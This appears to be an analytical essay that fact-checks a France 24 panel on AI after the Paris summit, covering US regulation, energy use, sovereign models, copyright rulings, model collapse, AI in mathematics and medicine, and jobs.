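In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI, so in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, but the threat of a lawsuit makes legislators more cautious. Vance has been very active in the campaign against technology rules in the US and Europe, according to Ifri, a French research institute on international affairs. The officials around him mainly argue that rules stifle innovation, that China is a threat and that regulation leads to censorship.

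Picard and Kahn had expected the federal government to leave the companies alone, and nobody on the panel foresaw how it would intervene again. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order calling on American companies to give the government their newest models 30 days before release, as the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory body, noted in a paper on the crisis. The ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models followed ten days later. The council called it a paradox that the American approach now closely resembled the Chinese one, in which the state asserts control. The federal government did leave discrimination and privacy largely alone, but it took firm control of the most capable models in the name of national security.

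### How little the panel said about existential risk

The first summit was about what Cole (2024), in *Can Europe get big tech on board at Paris AI Action Summit?*, called "the 'doomsday' risks posed by AI". Fifteen months later, only two remarks in the programme were about these risks, and Picard did not follow up on either.

The first was Chowdhury's observation that many people who once worried about existential risk "today are saying we should innovate". This is accurate about some heads of companies, but not about the best-known scientists who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Sam Altman signed it, and France 24 reported that just before the Paris summit he wrote in *Le Monde* that growth and jobs depended on letting "innovators innovate". Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, led an international report on AI safety, written by about a hundred experts, which came out twelve days before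 the programme and has a section on loss of control. Nobody on the panel mentioned the report, and it got little attention at the summit. AI for Good found it "somewhat out of kilter" with the rest of the event and recorded that a former Chinese ambassador to London had joked that it was too long to read.

O'Brien made the second remark in the last minute of the programme, saying that China had moved towards "more of a concern on AI risk and safety" in the previous six months, perhaps as the French had become less interested. There was good evidence for the change in China, since the Communist Party had called for a system of AI safety oversight in July 2024. But the Chinese word for safety also means security, and Chinese officials use it for the control of political information as well as for the risk of people losing control of AI. Macron had made safety a lower priority but had not dropped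 it, and O'Brien himself had said earlier that France had just set up its own AI safety institute.

Coulhon came near the subject once, when he hoped for "a network of intelligences" that people could control and criticise instead of "a superintelligence ruled by somebody". That worry about who owns a very powerful system assumes that its owner could rule it, which people who fear existential risk doubt. O'Brien quoted Stuart Russell only on the carbon emissions of data centres, though Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement and has argued for years that humans could lose control of advanced AI.

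Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" the day after the programme and asked for more urgency about the risks. *The Debate* does not seem to have returned to the question, and no known edition is mainly about the AI Act, the second day of the Paris summit or the New Delhi summit. Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, both called for safety at the New Delhi summit, according to Kapoor's *India AI summit* (2026). France 24 covered that summit in a special edition of another programme, *Entre Nous*, in which Delano D'Souza asked a guest what is at risk if AI is "left unchecked".

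## Energy, data, language and human work

The second half of France 24's Paris episode began with electricity. Picard said that AI would consume up to 9% of America's energy by 2030. He added that data centres in Europe already used 3% of its electricity and could use 8% by 2030, as much as Spain produces.

### How much electricity AI uses

Picard named no source. The American figure matches the top of a range that the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, published in May 2024. The institute forecast the share of the country's electricity that all data centres would use, including those that store photographs and run online shops. Picard applied the number to AI's share of all energy. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy Americans consume, so this made AI's demand look several times larger than the institute's forecast.

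For data centres as a whole, the 9% still looks reasonable. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that American data centres had used a little over 4% of the country's electricity in 2024 and would more than double their consumption by 2030. It expected European data centres, which used roughly 2% of Europe's electricity, to increase their consumption by about 70%, which would leave Europe well short of Picard's 8%. But demand is very uneven, and in Ireland data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024.

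O'Brien said Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, had told him at the summit that AI data centres caused a tiny fraction of the world's carbon emissions, but that people would need to start worrying if the centres' use of resources grew exponentially. The Agency's figures are consistent with both points. The Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds cause about 0.5% of the emissions from burning fuel, and its figures imply that their electricity use will grow by about 15% a year until 2030, which doubles it every five years. If their emissions grew as fast and everything else stayed the same, 0.5% would become 8% in twenty years. Cleaner power would slow that growth. O'Brien thought France's nuclear power was one of the main reasons companies wanted to build there, and a French kilowatt-hour causes only about a tenth of the emissions of an American one.

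The economists Anthony Harding and Juan Moreno-Cruz came to a similar view of AI's current energy use in *Watts and Botts*. According to a university press release reposted by plawiuk (2025), they found that AI in the United States used as much energy as Iceland, too little to notice nationally or globally, although electricity output and emissions could double in some places near data centres. They based the estimate on the tasks in existing jobs that AI could do, so it may miss uses that replace nobody's work, such as videos made for fun.

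Chowdhury said she was no climate expert and credited her friend Sasha Luccioni, of the AI company Hugging Face, who was working on energy ratings for AI models like the ones on fridges. Chowdhury wanted people to separate the energy used to train a model, which is high and already used by the time anyone asks it a question, from the energy needed to answer. The distinction is correct, but answering questions also uses a lot of energy in total. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT question used 0.34 watt-hours, and OpenAI said the next month that it received 2.5 billion prompts a day. That comes to 850 megawatt-hours a day, so in less than two days the answers use as much electricity as training GPT-3 did. Later models took far more energy to train, and companies keep training new ones, so training continues to use energy too.

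She also objected to using DeepSeek as proof that AI could be cheap. She said DeepSeek was efficient because it had learned, through distillation, from a larger existing model. This is true of the small versions of R1. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 worked examples and trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them, so a full account of their energy use should include a share of R1's. It is less clear whether her claim is true of R1 itself. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek copying its models' answers. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but admitted that the web pages it trained on contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

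Simon Colton, a professor of AI at Queen Mary University of London, had a simpler reason to doubt that efficiency would save energy. He told France 24's programme *Apropos* the same week that when something gets cheaper, people buy more of it. DeepSeek had wiped 600 billion dollars off the value of the chipmaker Nvidia, but Colton expected the extra uses to need just as many chips. He was right about the demand for chips. Nvidia's revenue was 46.7 billion dollars in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and in November 2026, Xinhua reported, the company announced 115.8 billion for a single quarter.

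*The Debate* returned to the subject on 12 November 2025 with *AI's insatiable appetite for cash, energy and data*. France 24 asked whether the boom was "already running out of road" and whether investors were chasing easy money at the expense of the rest of the economy. The question was reasonable, since OpenAI expected to take in 13 billion dollars that year and was spending much more. A year later the boom had not collapsed. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of 100 billion dollars a year by July 2026. But spending had also grown, and The Next Web reported in October that it had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so the question about investors is still open.

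### Sovereign AI and languages with little text

Picard said India wanted models in all its languages, which would also cost money. Chowdhury said the Indian government was holding a competition for home-grown models. She had often heard the phrase "sovereign AI" on her travels as the Biden administration's science envoy for AI. Countries wanted their own models for privacy and security, to cover their languages properly, and to keep out values that differed from theirs.

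Picard feared that AI would make cultures more alike, as television had done in France, where people lost their regional accents because they all watched the same eight o'clock news. (French schools had been punishing children for speaking Breton and Occitan long before television.) Kahn agreed that there was a risk but doubted that every country needed to train its own large model, which also might not be the best choice for the environment. Existing models have already learned from text from all over the internet, so a developer can often fine-tune one (train it a little further on local material) to handle a local language or task fairly well.

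The Indian start-up Sarvam AI, which the government selected in April 2025, adapted a Mistral model for Indian languages that May, and in February 2026 it presented two models it had trained from scratch. Kahn's approach of adapting an existing model is much cheaper, and probably enough for a country that mainly wants a chatbot its citizens can understand. But it depends on someone else continuing to release good models, and a government worried about being cut off, as Europeans were in June 2026, may decide that training its own is worth the extra cost.

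Fine-tuning does not help much when a language has hardly any digital text. Kahn suggested that speakers of these languages could tell their traditional stories to a chatbot, which would turn the speech into documents that developers could use to train a model. But the software must first be able to transcribe the language, which has become easier since the programme. In November 2025 Meta released a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, and in 78% of them it got fewer than one character in ten wrong.

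Someone also has to decide who owns the recordings. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of speech from volunteers in ten days in 2018. It used the recordings to build its own transcription software and refused to hand them to large technology companies. Kahn did not say who would control the stories in his plan, and Picard turned to that subject next.

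### Libraries, newspapers and copyright

Coulhon said that good AI needs computing power, qualified people, a business model and clean, interesting data. He imagined connecting all the world's libraries and having AI work through every country's art and literature, which he thought would be fantastic. Picard asked, "Or is it theft?", because many models rely on "everybody's personal data". Coulhon did not answer directly, but said that what should be open, what should be proprietary and where privacy begins were extremely interesting questions.

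Picard had conflated privacy with copyright. Privacy law protects personal data, which is information about a person, even a phone number that took no effort to create. Copyright protects works such as novels and photographs for a limited time. Coulhon's library could legally include a novel by Balzac, but including a living novelist's work would depend on the author's permission or an exception in the law.

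O'Brien brought the discussion back to copyright. At the summit, publishers and groups representing writers and musicians had signed a charter calling for protection and fair pay, but none of the AI companies had. He had already described the "zero signatories" from big tech in France 24's *Paris AI summit*, a report from the National Library. The culture minister, Rachida Dati, had just told the audience there that she wanted a "virtuous circle" between AI and culture. O'Brien did not think the charter would be enough to change the companies' behaviour, and the courts did more to change it.

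In the first important American ruling, the day after the programme, a judge found that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by copying Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal cases to build a rival search tool. In June 2025 another judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars for each of nearly half a million books. Meta won a similar case in the same week as the Anthropic ruling because the writers suing it had not shown that its models harmed their sales, though the judge wrote that such training would often be illegal. In Europe, the High Court in London decided in November that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised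 song lyrics.

In America, then, theft was a fair word for how some companies obtained books, but two judges did not think it fitted the training. O'Brien was too optimistic when he said the US Copyright Office considered existing law strong enough to deal with many of the questions about AI. The opinion he cited covered only whether works made with AI can have copyright. In May the Office published a separate draft on training, which said that some of it would need the owners' permission.

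O'Brien worried more about enforcement, because authors can rarely see what a company has trained on. According to the podcast The Co-Write Room, the French Senate has unanimously passed a bill that would ease this problem by having courts presume that a company used a protected work unless the company proves it did not. A bill also needs the National Assembly's approval to become law.

Some publishers preferred to sell access to their work. O'Brien mentioned that the news agency AFP had just given Mistral access to its journalists' stories. AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, also discussed the deal on the media show *Scoop*, in France 24's *Artificial intelligence and the future of journalism*. Chowdhury complained that publishers were "handing over their data sets" while the journalists who wrote the articles did not get adequate pay. Mistral pays for its chatbot to look up AFP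 stories when it answers questions, not to train on them, so the deal is a poor example of a handover. Chowdhury's concern about pay is reasonable, but publishers can address it, as *Le Monde* does by passing a quarter of its income from such deals on to its journalists. O'Brien pointed out that freelance writers and small artists have no organisation like AFP to negotiate for them.

### Whether AI can write as well as a journalist

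Chowdhury thought that exploiting journalists was also self-defeating, because "no AI can ever write as well as a journalist". It could imitate Kahn's style, she said, but it would not have the knowledge he had gained over years of reporting. While writing his book, Kahn had given a model samples of his prose and could not get it to write as well as he did, but he was "not sure that's gonna be true forever". He thought AI might already be good enough for some copy editing.

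Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran a test close to Kahn's in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They asked graduates of creative writing programmes and several chatbots to write short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the chatbots had only instructions and examples, as in Kahn's attempt, expert readers strongly preferred the humans' passages. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages for both style and quality. This suggests that "ever" was too strong, although passages of at most 450 words are little evidence of how AI would handle a whole book.

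Kahn said that journalists will still have to investigate, hold public figures to account and find facts that are not yet public, whoever or whatever writes the article. This is a better argument than Chowdhury's because it does not depend on how well AI writes. A model can search millions of published records and may notice something everyone has missed, but it cannot find what nobody has written down. A frightened witness may also want to meet a journalist before trusting them.

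In fiction, he hoped audiences would notice that AI work is inauthentic and prefer human work because, he said, art is communication from one person to another and an AI system has no experience of life to convey. Music has since provided a test. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song by an act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country song downloads, according to *AI song tops the charts* (Dawson, Mack and Williams, 2025). Few people buy downloads now, so a few thousand sales can be enough. The streaming company Deezer says that 97% of listeners cannot tell AI songs from human ones, according to Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*. People evidently do not hear the inauthenticity, but they may still care about it, since 80% of those in Deezer's survey wanted clear labels.

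### Training models on their own output

Chowdhury had another reason to think that AI companies will always need human writers. She compared repeatedly training models on AI-generated text to inbreeding in animals, and said that it makes the models' output drift away from reality, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Model collapse happens because a model learns from a limited sample. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare fact, and a model writes a thousand texts, each with the same chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. If so, a new model trained only on those texts cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model in the chain. Rare things disappear first, and small errors build up. Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov, Yiren Zhao and colleagues showed the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).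 They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

That experiment replaced all the human text. When the researchers kept 10% of it in each round, quality fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow by the same amount in every generation. If the old data are kept, the second generation adds only a quarter of that amount, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Developers keep their old data, so a complete collapse is unlikely. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) described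 conditions in which even one artificial example in a thousand can stop a larger data set from improving a model.

Training on AI text can even improve a model if someone removes the mistakes. DeepSeek's small models improved by learning from a stronger model's answers, after DeepSeek had filtered out many of the bad ones. This was the distillation Chowdhury had described eight minutes earlier. Filtering is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and much harder for news. Her argument is therefore strongest for journalism, because old text cannot cover new events, though companies won't necessarily pay for the reporting they need.

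### Terence Tao's student

Picard suggested to Coulhon, a mathematician, that machines could take over in technical subjects. Coulhon answered that Terence Tao, "probably the best living mathematician", had said a few months earlier that he used AI as he would a moderately gifted undergraduate. Coulhon was not sure whether this was still true, and Picard remarked that people used to say similar things about chess.

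Tao's actual assessment was kinder. After trying OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, he compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. He thought one or two further improvements might bring it to the level of a competent one, which would be of real use in research.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. On 4 December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, and a computer has checked the main proof.

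Coulhon predicted that "at least for some time" the best results would come from human and artificial intelligence together. People are still involved in mathematics, but their role has changed. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They said that AI had produced the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

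His other example was medical diagnosis, where he thought it obvious that specialists must interpret the images AI has sorted. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women supports combining AI with specialists. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. But it is less obvious than he thought that specialists will remain necessary. In a Microsoft study that October, an AI system working alone on very difficult simulated cases was right 83% of the time, while generalist doctors with reference books were right 36% of the time.

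### Jobs

The Paris panel said little about jobs other than those of writers, mathematicians and doctors. Colton, on *Apropos*, expected executives to choose AI whenever it could do a job more cheaply, whatever they said about freeing staff from drudgery. Colton also wanted governments to discuss a four-day week and a basic income.

*The Debate* took up the subject in December 2025, when Picard asked whether people should still define themselves by how they earn a living. One guest was Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies digital labour, including the poorly paid work of labelling the data that AI systems learn from. He wrote in *When Work-Life Balance Becomes Work-Work-Work* that the panel also discussed what to expect as inequality grows and technology speeds up. The other guests were Dipty Chander, who heads the organisation E-mma, the consultant Benjamin Chaminade and the economist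 Gilles Saint-Paul. In May 2026 France 24 broadcast another 44-minute edition, *Is Africa ready for the AI revolution?*, whose subtitle mentioned jobs, the scramble for resources and digital sovereignty.

In France, 62% of people think AI puts jobs at risk, according to a survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French treasury (Direction générale du Trésor). AI can destroy jobs by doing people's work, but it can also make companies more productive, so that they sell and hire more. In June 2026 the treasury judged the effect on total employment "relatively small for now" and the net result uncertain. A small change in the total can still hide serious losses for particular groups, and the treasury wanted the state to help affected workers move to other occupations.
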